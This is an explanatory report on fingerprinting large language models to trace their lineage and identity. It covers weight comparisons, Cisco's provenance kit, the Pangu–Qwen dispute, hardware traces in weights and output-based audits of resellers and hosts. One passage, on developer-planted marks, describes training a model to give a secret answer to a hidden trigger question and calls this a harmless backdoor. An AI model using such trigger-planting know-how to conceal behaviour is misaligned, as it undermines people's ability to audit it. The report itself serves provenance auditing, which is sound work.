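Cosine similarity works only if each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Pruning can break this correspondence by removing whole parts of a model. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with smaller models pruned from it and got cosine similarities of 0.02 to 0.03, no higher than for unrelated models. Researchers have developed two other kinds of fingerprint that do not require matching individual weights.

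Spectral methods look at the overall effect of each weight matrix, a grid of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values, $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$, measure how strongly it stretches them along each of its main directions. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, summarise the 128 largest singular values of one matrix in each layer with a single number:

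$$f=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

$f$ is 128 if all 128 values are equal, and close to 1 if one value is much larger than the others. The researchers average $f$ over eight bands of layers, from the first to the last, so every model gets eight numbers, however many layers it has. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight numbers.

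Other methods compare internal representations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. An investigator gives both models the same texts and checks whether their representations of those texts form similar patterns. A common measure of this similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1.

Tang and colleagues found two serious faults in this approach. First, CKA can be high even for unrelated data. Two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, had a CKA of 0.976, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. Second, unrelated models do have similar internal patterns. Seven models with no shared ancestry scored between 0.61 and 0.80 under the corrected formula. Versions of the same models with random weights averaged only 0.46, so training had made the models more alike, perhaps because developers train on similar text for similar tasks.

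In practice, this causes many false matches. In Tang and colleagues' main test, three methods that compare representations or attention (how much a model draws on each earlier word) found every related pair at a cut-off of 0.5. But they correctly rejected only 0%, 2.1% and 28.6% of unrelated pairs.

The 28.6% figure is for a method that did much better in its developers' own tests. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes one word in a sentence to flip its meaning, then measures how the model's attention shifts. The paper reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. In the later test by Tang and colleagues, unrelated models averaged 0.75. Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so neither figure comes from a neutral party. But the gap suggests that a fingerprint's reported accuracy can depend heavily on who tests it and on which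 models.

Their own method measures how much each layer changes the internal state instead of comparing the states themselves. For layer $l$, the main quantity is

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the state entering the layer and $h^{(l+1)}$ is the state leaving it. With two related measures added, it classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly.

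The table shows how similar altered models remained to their source. Most of the direct cosines and all the figures for layer updates come from Tang and colleagues. Bin Adil and Aamir measured the cosine for the quantised copy, and Zhang and colleagues measured it for the merge. The spectral figures come from He and colleagues.

| Change to the model | Direct cosine | Spectral | Layer updates |
|---|---|---|---|
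| Light or moderate fine-tuning | 0.998 or more | 0.996 or more | 0.999 or more |
| Extensive further training | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Quantisation | 0.998 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.88 on average |
| Pruning that removes whole parts | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.91 on average |
| Merging, compared with each parent | 0.999 | No figure | 0.81 on average |
| None: unrelated models | 0.03 on average | 0.23 at most | 0.25 on average |

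The researchers tested different models, and a score of 0.9 means different things in different columns. Each column is therefore best compared with its own bottom row. Direct cosines separate related from unrelated models most widely, but they work only when the shapes match.

For merged models, weights can reveal the recipe as well as the parents. Merging usually adds up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the proportions $\alpha_i$ that best satisfy

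$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

where $y$ is a sample of the merged model's weights and each $x_i$ is the matching sample from a possible parent. The maker of Monarch-7B had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of candidates, though. When the researchers supplied a model's grandparents but not its true parent, the tool assigned a proportion of 0.44 to one grandparent, which described distant ancestry and not a recipe.

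Distillation into a model with separate weights leaves no such trace. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM-7B, which combines Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its cosine similarity was 0.9997 with Llama 2 but 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0.00 with MPT, because its developers merged the models' output behaviour instead of their weights. Zhang and colleagues' own attention method gave about 0.79 for both OpenLLaMA and MPT, but this is weak evidence of a link because unrelated models averaged 0.75 in the later test.

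High similarity can also come from shared data. *TokenPrint* (2026) tested a token-based fingerprint on 32 models, and the most similar group had identical training data but no shared weights. Image models are even harder to trace. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) describes a representation-based fingerprint that identified families of image models well but matched only four of eight derivatives to the right parent.

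### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, combines several fingerprints in one free program. It works on any transformer model with downloadable weights, and nearly all current language models are transformers.

The kit works in two stages. In the first, it reads the files that describe a model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers. If two models have matching specifications, it labels them related in milliseconds, without loading the weights. Otherwise it goes on to a second stage and calculates five signals from the weights, which Cisco describes as follows:

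1. Embedding geometry. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it knows. The kit measures how close certain tokens lie to one another in each model and compares the two patterns.
2. Embedding lengths. The sizes of these lists reflect how often each token appeared in training, so the kit compares their distributions.
3. Normalisation layers. These small layers keep the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
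4. Layer energy. The kit measures the overall size of the weights in each layer and compares the curves from first layer to last.
5. Weight values. The kit compares samples from corresponding layers, which should show almost no correlation if the developers trained the models independently.

Each signal $s_k$ gets a weight $w_k$, and the kit combines them into one score:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{k\in K}w_k s_k}{\sum_{k\in K}w_k}$$

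$K$ is the set of signals the kit could calculate. For example, if two models have different numbers of layers, the kit drops any signal that requires the same number of layers and uses the others.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit got four pairs wrong. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy, including those another organisation had released under a new name, and it correctly identified Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA as unrelated.

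The balance between misses and false matches matters more than the total number of errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the kit found 94.6% of the related pairs (its recall) and that 98.1% of its matches were correct (its precision). The kit made four errors, and only one split fits both figures. It missed 3 of the 55 related pairs (52/55 = 94.5%) and falsely matched 1 of the 56 unrelated pairs (52/53 = 98.1%). Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme alterations, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers. This would explain the misses but not the false match.

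According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the company used a benchmark of 111 pairs to decide how much each signal should count. It also measured the kit's accuracy on 111 pairs. If these were the same pairs, as the matching number suggests, the kit will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

A first-stage match also counts as a "Confirmed Match" in the documentation, even though the kit has not yet compared any weights. But Cisco's own definition of descent requires more than shared structure. An investigator should calculate the score from the weights in every case, as Chang and colleagues did when they used the kit to study NVIDIA models built on Qwen.

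### One model against two million

An authority that learns of Alder's age penalty might want to compare Alder with each of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. At a rate of one false match in 56, or 1.8%, the search would produce about 36,000 false matches. If Alder had 500 derivatives on the site, the kit would find about 473 of them, but only 1.3% of the models it flagged would be derivatives of Alder.

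The number of false matches would probably be much lower, because Cisco chose its test pairs to be difficult. The unrelated pairs included independent copies of well-known designs, as well as models that split text into the same tokens. Most models on Hugging Face would resemble Alder less than the models in those pairs resembled each other. Even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, though, the authority would still have about 360 false matches to investigate.

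One error also doesn't establish the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for one error in 56 runs from about 0.05% to 9.6%, or from 900 to 190,000 false matches in 2 million. A perfect score on a small test is not much more reassuring. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons and named the right parent for all 13 derivatives, but a tool with a true false-match rate as high as 2.8% could produce the same result. A tool would have to make no errors on about 6 million unrelated pairs to show, with 95% confidence, that it makes fewer than one false match in 2 million.

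The size of a fingerprint also limits how many models it can tell apart. He and colleagues reduce each model to eight numbers. In the table's spectral column, the lowest score of any altered copy is about 0.91. If the eight numbers were independent draws from a normal distribution, two unrelated models would score above 0.91 once in roughly 4,200 comparisons, or about 470 times in a search of 2 million models.

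False matches would also come in clusters. If the kit wrongly matched Alder with one popular base model, it would probably match Alder with most of that model's fine-tuned versions too. Checking these matches would take less work than their number suggests, since an investigator who ruled out the base model would have good reason to rule out its fine-tuned versions.

Finding a model's parent is much easier than finding its descendants. An investigator who has Birch can compare it with Cisco's database of about 150 base models. At a false-match rate of 1.8%, this would give two or three false matches, few enough for an expert to check by hand. Even in the larger search for Alder's descendants, the authority could shorten the list by excluding models that predate Alder and then running a second kind of fingerprint on the rest. The second test helps most if its errors don't overlap with those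 of the first.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The public dispute that followed showed how little a single similarity score can settle. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the score and the dispute.

The group looked at attention matrices, the weights that determine how a model relates each word to the others. For each layer $l$ it calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of these weights, which measures how widely they vary. Plotted from the first layer to the last, the values form a curve, and the group calculated the correlation between the curves of the two models:

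$$r=\frac{\sum_l(\sigma_l^A-\bar\sigma^A)(\sigma_l^B-\bar\sigma^B)}{\sqrt{\sum_l(\sigma_l^A-\bar\sigma^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_l(\sigma_l^B-\bar\sigma^B)^2}}$$

Here $A$ is Pangu, $B$ is Qwen, and a bar marks the average over all layers. The correlation was 0.927. Unrelated pairs usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7, while derivatives scored above 0.9 with their parents.

Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen. The group's repository went offline, and the international press covered the dispute, but no neutral party could repeat the calculation. People argued for days about the score of 0.927 before they saw it compared with the scores for unrelated models.

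Those background scores are a reason for doubt. If the curves of unrelated models had nothing in common, their correlations would average about zero. Scores of 0.3 to 0.7 mean that separately trained models tend to have similar curves, perhaps because developers use similar designs and training methods. Models from two companies that worked in especially similar ways might get an especially high score. A curve also contains only one number per layer, so comparing curves is far less able to reveal differences than comparing millions of weights.

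Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested this kind of statistic more systematically. They compared models that different developers had trained independently with models of different sizes from the same series. None of these models descended from another. The statistic separated the two groups poorly, and their scores overlapped substantially around a cut-off of 0.92. Because the scores were rescaled, this cut-off may not correspond exactly to a raw correlation of 0.92. But the overlap suggests that a high score can result from a similar training process or chance, as well as from copied weights.

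Their alternative calculates $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$ for each matrix, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and then correlates the results from layer to layer. On more than 110 pairs of models, it separated independent models, models from one series and models with a shared base more clearly than three older methods did. This is a little surprising, because when the weights in a matrix average about zero, the quantity is just their standard deviation multiplied by a constant. The improvement may come from other choices, such as averaging over seven types of matrix.

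None of this shows that Huawei trained Pangu independently. Chen and colleagues also found that the older statistic gives high scores to models that do share a base, so 0.927 was a good reason to investigate. Direct cosines between matrices of the same shape in the two models could have provided stronger evidence, because Llama 2's descendants still had cosines above 0.5 with it after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Huawei could also have let an independent expert examine its training logs and early versions of the model.

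Weight comparisons were more decisive in the case of Reflection-70B, which a developer marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024. Volunteers compared its weights and found that the claims did not hold up. Bin Adil and Aamir note that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills having free time.

### Traces of the chips

Weights can also contain evidence of the hardware used to create them. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of models from Chinese companies. The United States requires a licence to export NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China, and no one has reported such a licence.

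The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. A computer generates them from a starting value called a seed, and their arrangement in the model depends on the chip. Training changes these numbers but does not erase every trace of them. DePue recovered the traces and then searched for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released since April 2026 matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched NVIDIA's older Hopper chips. For two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

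The study handles false matches more convincingly than the lineage tools do. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some would fit well by luck. Unemployment Labs calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above ordinary variation. The method's results also agreed with the developers' public statements for all 24 models whose hardware they had disclosed.

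The traces show which chips created the initial weights, which suggests but does not prove that the same chips did the training. Specially configured AMD hardware could leave the same pattern. The study ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found it very unlikely for the other five models, though AMD's hardware is also subject to export restrictions. The results do not show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. A Hopper match also does not identify the exact chip, because three Hopper chips leave the same trace.

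For tracking harm, the seeds may be more useful than the chips. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, and the study suggests K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. A shared seed is a good reason to compare the two models' weights, but it would not establish descent by itself. Cisco explicitly does not count separate training runs that happen to use the same seed as descent. The study also found that most of Kimi K2.7-Code came from Hopper-era weights while a small part matched Blackwell, so the method can sometimes distinguish an inherited component from a newer one.

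### What a match can prove

How much a match proves depends on what an investigator already had reason to believe. Bayes' theorem expresses this in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after the match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{related})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{unrelated})}$$

In Cisco's test results, the fraction is 94.5% divided by 1.8%, or about 53. Suppose a former employee says that Birch came from Alder, and an investigator puts the odds at 1 to 10 before running the kit. A match raises the odds to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. If the investigator instead picked Birch at random from 2 million models, 500 of them derived from Alder, the probability after a match would be only 1.3%.

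This calculation uses only the fact that the score passed 0.70. A very high score on a direct comparison is much stronger evidence. If half a million sampled weights in Birch had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the corresponding weights in Alder, coincidence would not plausibly explain the match, even after a search of millions of models.

But such a score would not show which model came from the other. The cosine of $a$ and $b$ is the same in either order, so it would be equally high if Alder came from Birch or if both came from a third model. An investigator would need release dates, training logs or early versions to establish the direction. Closely related parents are also hard to tell apart. Some fine-tunes match two versions of a Mistral model almost equally well, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool then reports a tie. The tool also once mislabelled a fine-tune as a quantised copy because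 the fine-tuning had changed the weights so little.

Developers of these tools are careful about what they claim. Bin Adil and Aamir share Cisco's concern about false accusations, so their tool names a parent only if it calculates a probability of at least 90%. It describes the weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" that parent. On the Hugging Face page for its fingerprint files, Cisco warns users not to treat similarity scores as legal proof of lineage.

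That warning makes sense for a score alone, but civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Expert evidence could meet that standard if it included a direct cosine near 1, scores for many unrelated models of the same shape, a second method that agreed, and dates that fitted the claimed order. The other side's expert should be able to repeat the calculation from the same files, which was impossible in the Pangu dispute. A score of 0.72 from the kit should not be enough alone to hold a company liable.

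An authority needs much less evidence to demand a re-test. The kit's ordinary threshold would be enough if a person reviewed the matches first.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter the model in ways that defeat many fingerprints, so a missing match does not prove that the model is independent. If a registry cleared every model without a match, it would reward the people who did the most to disguise theirs. The registry should instead record "no relationship found", along with the method and tool version used.

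A registry could easily store these fingerprints. Bin Adil and Aamir's takes up about 1.5 megabytes, and Tang and colleagues' less than 0.3, even for a model with a trillion weights. A vendor could therefore give a registry a fingerprint without handing over the model. The registry would need some assurance that the fingerprint came from the model the vendor sells. An inspector could watch the vendor generate it, or check it against a customer's copy of the model.

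In the invented chain, anyone can download Alder, so only someone who also has Birch's weights can compare the two. If the US vendor gave the European firm a copy of Birch, the firm could run the comparison in minutes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the cosine should be close to 1, and the firm would then have good reason to run the researchers' paired CVs through Cedar. If the vendor offered Birch only through an API, the firm couldn't make the comparison. The woman in Lyon wouldn't have Birch's weights in either case. She could ask a court to order an examination of Birch, but she would first have to convince it that there was something to find, and she has seen only Cedar's ranking.

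## Identifying a model from its outputs

Anyone with a customer's account can send applications to Cedar and read the rankings it returns, but outsiders cannot examine Birch's weights. The rankings may be enough to detect the age penalty, since an investigator could submit the researchers' paired CVs and count how often the older applicant ranks lower. But the result would not show which model Cedar runs on, so the investigator would not know which earlier findings to look up or which other products might have the same fault.

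Researchers have developed several ways to identify a model from its answers. How well these methods work depends partly on how much of the output a service reveals.

### Three levels of access

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The service then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. Most users see only the chosen tokens, so they need many answers to estimate the probabilities.

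Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 of these from a single request to work out the precision of a model's logits. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of each probability is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens. The researchers searched for a constant that, when added to all 20 logarithms, gave numbers that a given format can store. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

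| Access | What the investigator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written answers or rankings | Statistical comparisons over many questions |
| Output probabilities | The chance of each likely next token | Stronger tests with fewer requests |
| Full weights | The model itself | All of these tests, plus direct comparison of weights |

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that methods that use only text are generally less reliable than those that use weights, because outputs vary randomly. But an investigator may have more access to one model than to the other. Anyone can download Alder and calculate its probabilities, even if Cedar returns only text. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test for this situation that uses the source model's logits to design questions for the suspect model.

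### Questions that separate models

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify models by the obscure facts they remember or misremember. Most models know common facts, so those do not help to tell them apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model may give a different answer each time. In between are questions that one model answers consistently, sometimes with the same mistake, while other models often answer differently. KBF uses these to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises:

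1. The auditor asks the genuine model for lesser-known numerical facts on a chosen subject and turns each one into a short question.
2. The auditor asks each question again under several settings and keeps those that always get the same answer, right or wrong.
3. The auditor asks the genuine model once more and counts how often it departs from its stored answers. A cautious upper estimate of this rate is $p_0$.
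4. The auditor puts the same questions to the reseller and counts $k$ mismatches in $n$ usable answers.
5. The auditor calculates how likely at least $k$ mismatches would be if the true rate were $p_0$:

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

If the probability is below 5%, KBF reports that the services differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, departed from its own answers on 1.3% of 224 questions, which gives a $p_0$ of about 4.4%. One reseller's version failed with a mismatch rate of 13.4%, while another passed with 5.4% because chance could easily explain such a small excess over $p_0$.

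In tests on 16 hosted models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, or in 28 more in September 2026, but 44 checks are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of almost 7%. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation. When Fang and colleagues audited 28 models on six resale platforms, 7 failed, including 6 advertised as Claude.

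KBF can test whether a service matches a particular model, but a mismatch does not rule out that the service runs a descendant of that model. Birch could fail a comparison with Alder because fine-tuning changed some of its answers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes claims about a model's family, its version, the service that hosts it and the route of a single request. Evidence for one claim does not prove the others.

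If the investigator does not know which model to suspect, they can compare the service with a list of candidates. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, describe a tool that starts with a question suited to the service, because many products refuse questions outside their subject. For Cedar, this might be how to weigh experience against qualifications. The tool then makes three comparisons:

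- It puts the same question to every candidate and compares their answers with the service's answer.
- It gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer and checks whose continuation is closest to the real one.
- It asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question about the service's answer and compares the replies.

The researchers tested 12 models under 18 sets of instructions. AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases, compared with 48.1% for the best older tool. The gap narrowed when they cut the list to 12 candidates and gave the older tool reference samples from many different sets of instructions, with AdaptPrint scoring 87.0% and the older tool 78.2%. AdaptPrint also ranked the parent model first in 8 of 12 tests on fine-tuned models. This is encouraging for tracing Birch to Alder, but those 12 tests covered only two models,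 both fine-tuned from the same Llama model with LoRA.

A tool that always names the closest candidate will be wrong whenever the true model is missing from the list. AdaptPrint can therefore return "none of these" if the top two scores are too close. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unknown models, but also more correct matches.

### From resemblance to descent

The Pangu dispute showed that a similarity score needs a baseline. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the suspect model's outputs with those of the alleged parent and of several unrelated control models. The suspect counts as a derivative only if its outputs match the alleged parent's significantly more often than they match those of any control.

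The choice of controls matters because an independent model trained on data similar to Alder's could look like Alder's derivative if the controls had little training data in common with Alder. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives.

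*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) shows how a fingerprint based on token counts can fail on new models. Many APIs report how many tokens a question contained. Two services that split text in the same way should give matching counts, apart from a fixed difference caused by hidden instructions. A threshold based on these counts correctly sorted all 12 pairs of services used to choose it. Chen could get enough data for only six of 12 new pairs, and the test recognised two of the four pairs from the same family. A match shows only that two services split text in the same way, which unrelated models can also do.

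Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a more direct test of descent, based on the order of the training data. Models tend to remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones. If a developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's familiarity with the examples should have nothing to do with their order. The test measures the correlation

$$\rho\left(\log\mu(x_i),t_i\right)$$

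where $\mu(x_i)$ is the probability that the suspect model gives to training example $x_i$, and $t_i$ is the example's place in the order. The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

Unlike a comparison of weights, this test also indicates which model came first, because the order of Alder's training data could not have influenced an older model. But Alder's developer would have to supply that order, and the test works best with output probabilities. The researchers also developed a version that needs only a few hundred tokens of text from the suspect model, but it requires repeating the last part of the original training several times with the data reshuffled, which could be expensive for a large model.

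### Whether two services behave alike

An investigator may want to know only whether a service has changed, for instance whether the European firm has replaced Birch while keeping the name Cedar. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, test for this using text alone. Their system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of questions and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It repeats this later and calculates the energy distance between the old answers $X$ and the new ones $Y$:

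$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

$X'$ and $Y'$ are additional answers from the same two batches. $E$ is large if answers from different batches are further apart than answers from the same batch. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the system mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times and recalculates $E$ for each split. If few of these splits give a value as large as the original, the service has probably changed.

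In controlled trials, the system detected changes in model family, version, hosting software and quantisation at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The test does not identify the cause of a change, which may have nothing to do with the model. When it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Someone would also have to start monitoring Cedar before the firm replaced Birch, because the test needs a sample of the old behaviour.

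### Instructions, sampling and routing

Instructions can change a model's answers more than the question does, particularly when they are much longer than the question. Fang and colleagues tested KBF and four older tools on services with different role instructions, temperatures and background documents. In 30 checks of genuine models, KBF raised no false alarms, while the older tools raised 6, 19, 23 and 29. The developers of the tool that raised 29 designed it to detect any difference in outputs, and new instructions cause one, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. But an investigator who used it on Cedar could mistake the effect of the firm's instructions for a different model.

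Temperature can also make one model look like two different models. If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the model picks the more likely one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. An investigator who does not know the temperature should compare models at several temperatures, or use questions that get the same answer at all of them.

Routing is harder to deal with, because a service can send some requests to one model and the rest to another. If the genuine model has a mismatch rate of $m_0$, the substitute $m_1$ and the service $m$, the share of requests going to the substitute is roughly

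$$\pi=\frac{m-m_0}{m_1-m_0}$$

If the rate is 2% for the genuine model, 42% for the substitute and 12% for the reseller, the substitute is answering about a quarter of the reseller's requests. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions caught 95% of resellers once a cheap substitute handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle between 22% and 55% of requests to be caught as often. A reseller that substitutes less often will frequently escape detection. One that recognises the test questions could send all of them to the genuine model, so auditors need to keep writing new ones.

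### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a mark before release. For example, Alder's developer could have:

1. chosen a strange question and a random eight-letter answer;
2. trained Alder to give that answer to that question, while leaving its other behaviour almost unchanged;
3. kept the pair secret and given its hash to a third party, to prove later when it had chosen them;
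4. put the question to any product it suspected of using Alder.

A model that picked eight letters at random would answer correctly about once in 209 billion attempts, so a correct answer would be very strong evidence of the model's identity. Other marks create a statistical pattern throughout a model's text.

However, the developer has to plant marks before releasing the model, so they cannot help with models already in circulation. Fine-tuning often destroys patterns in the text, according to earlier work that Kuditipudi and colleagues cite. A secret question and answer is a harmless backdoor, and backdoors vary widely in how well they survive further training. The question and answer also become much less useful once they are public, since a vendor could filter out the question and a rival could train an unrelated model to give the same answer. An agent like Cedar might also refuse the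 question because it has nothing to do with recruitment.

Developers also have mixed incentives to use marks. A mark can help a developer catch a company that breaks the model's licence, but it can connect the developer's model to harm in someone else's product. If a registry relies on marks, an independent body should hold the secret questions so that the developer cannot decide which cases to investigate.

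### Nvidia's Nemotron models and Qwen

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues published a study by Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models. It examined whether a model's lineage can still be detected after another company has retrained and released it. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents whose weights its models started from, so they could check the fingerprints against the known lineage.

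The researchers used two fingerprints. They calculated Cisco's, a score based on weights, for 184 models. VAIL's covers 1,159 models and is based on outputs, but it requires logits as well as text, so an investigator who could only read Cedar's answers could not use it. The method runs fixed tokens through a model, fits a simple linear approximation to the resulting logits and records the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how it stretches or shrinks its inputs.

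For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 100 most similar models in the catalogue using VAIL's method and the 15 most similar using Cisco's. They counted how many of these neighbours were Qwen models. If Nemotron models did not especially resemble Qwen models, Qwen's average share of the neighbours should be close to its share of the whole catalogue, called the base rate.

| Nemotron models by origin of weights | Qwen neighbours by outputs, average and range | Qwen neighbours by weights, average and range |
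|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (0–54%) | 20.9% (7–33%) |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% (1–38%) | 11.9% (7–33%) |
| Llama | 3.9% (0–18%) | 0% |
| Base rate | 14.9% | 12.0% |

The 27 Qwen-based models compared by outputs had 1.89 times as many Qwen neighbours as the base rate would predict (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.24), and the 22 compared by weights had 1.74 times as many. Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. Of 100,000 random reassignments of the models to the groups, only one matched the strength of the real ordering by outputs, and none did by weights. Qwen made up 14.9% of the output-based neighbours of Google's models, exactly the base rate, and only 2.2% of those of Meta's models.

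This is good evidence that model families keep detectable traces of their origin, but the method cannot settle the ancestry of one model because the ranges overlap. At least one Qwen-based Nemotron had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by output, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38. The median share of Qwen neighbours was also similar, at 25% for the Qwen-based models and 21% for NVIDIA's own. A new model with a share of 23% could plausibly belong to either group.

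Some of the resemblance may not come from descent. NVIDIA's own models had more Qwen neighbours than the base rate when compared by outputs, but not when compared by weights. One possible reason is that NVIDIA used Qwen models to write training data, which could affect a model's behaviour without making its weights similar to Qwen's. The study could not separate this explanation from differences between the catalogues or fingerprints. Several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are also close variants of each other, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

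### Kimi on different hosts

Users of Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 complained that it worked less reliably on some hosts than on others, particularly when making tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software. Cedar might use one to open an applicant's file. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's model makes tool calls in response to the same requests, and whether the calls follow the required format.

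Moonshot published results from 15 November 2025 for two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and the September version of Kimi K2. The share of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls that were correctly formatted ranged from 100% on Moonshot's service and Fireworks to 83% on Chutes. The model made 3,657 tool calls on Chutes and 1,958 on Moonshot's service. The September version made about half as many tool calls on Nebius as on Moonshot's service. On Groq, its tool calls were all correctly formatted, but it often made them on different occasions than it did on Moonshot's service.

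The same model can behave differently from run to run, even on the same service. Moonshot scores how closely two services match on when they make a tool call, with 100% meaning a perfect match. When it ran Kimi K2 Thinking repeatedly on its own service, the average score was 76%, so it accepted any host that scored at least 73%.

A host can get a low score even when it uses the right model. Moonshot advised hosts to update their software, correct the labels on earlier tool calls and force the output into the required format. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation into the form a model expects. All these changes can affect a model's behaviour without altering its weights.

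The choice of test can also change which hosts look reliable, because a service can vary in its wording and still perform a particular task well. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that DeepInfra was the least stable host of the September version of Kimi K2, with almost every check detecting a change. Yet in Moonshot's test that month, all of DeepInfra's tool calls for the same version were correctly formatted.

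Moonshot later replaced the tool with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, covering settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot had earlier traced many odd benchmark scores to the misuse of settings such as temperature, and began enforcing fixed values on its own service. The settings check tests whether other hosts enforce them too. Running all six checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. After testing various hosts, Moonshot called the differences between its own service and others "widespread".

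Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so its rankings are not neutral. Still, it has published the code and half of the original tool-call test set, so hosts can repeat much of the work. The results are a reason for a registry to record the host, settings and software version with every finding, as well as the model, because a fault found on one host may come from the way that host runs the model.

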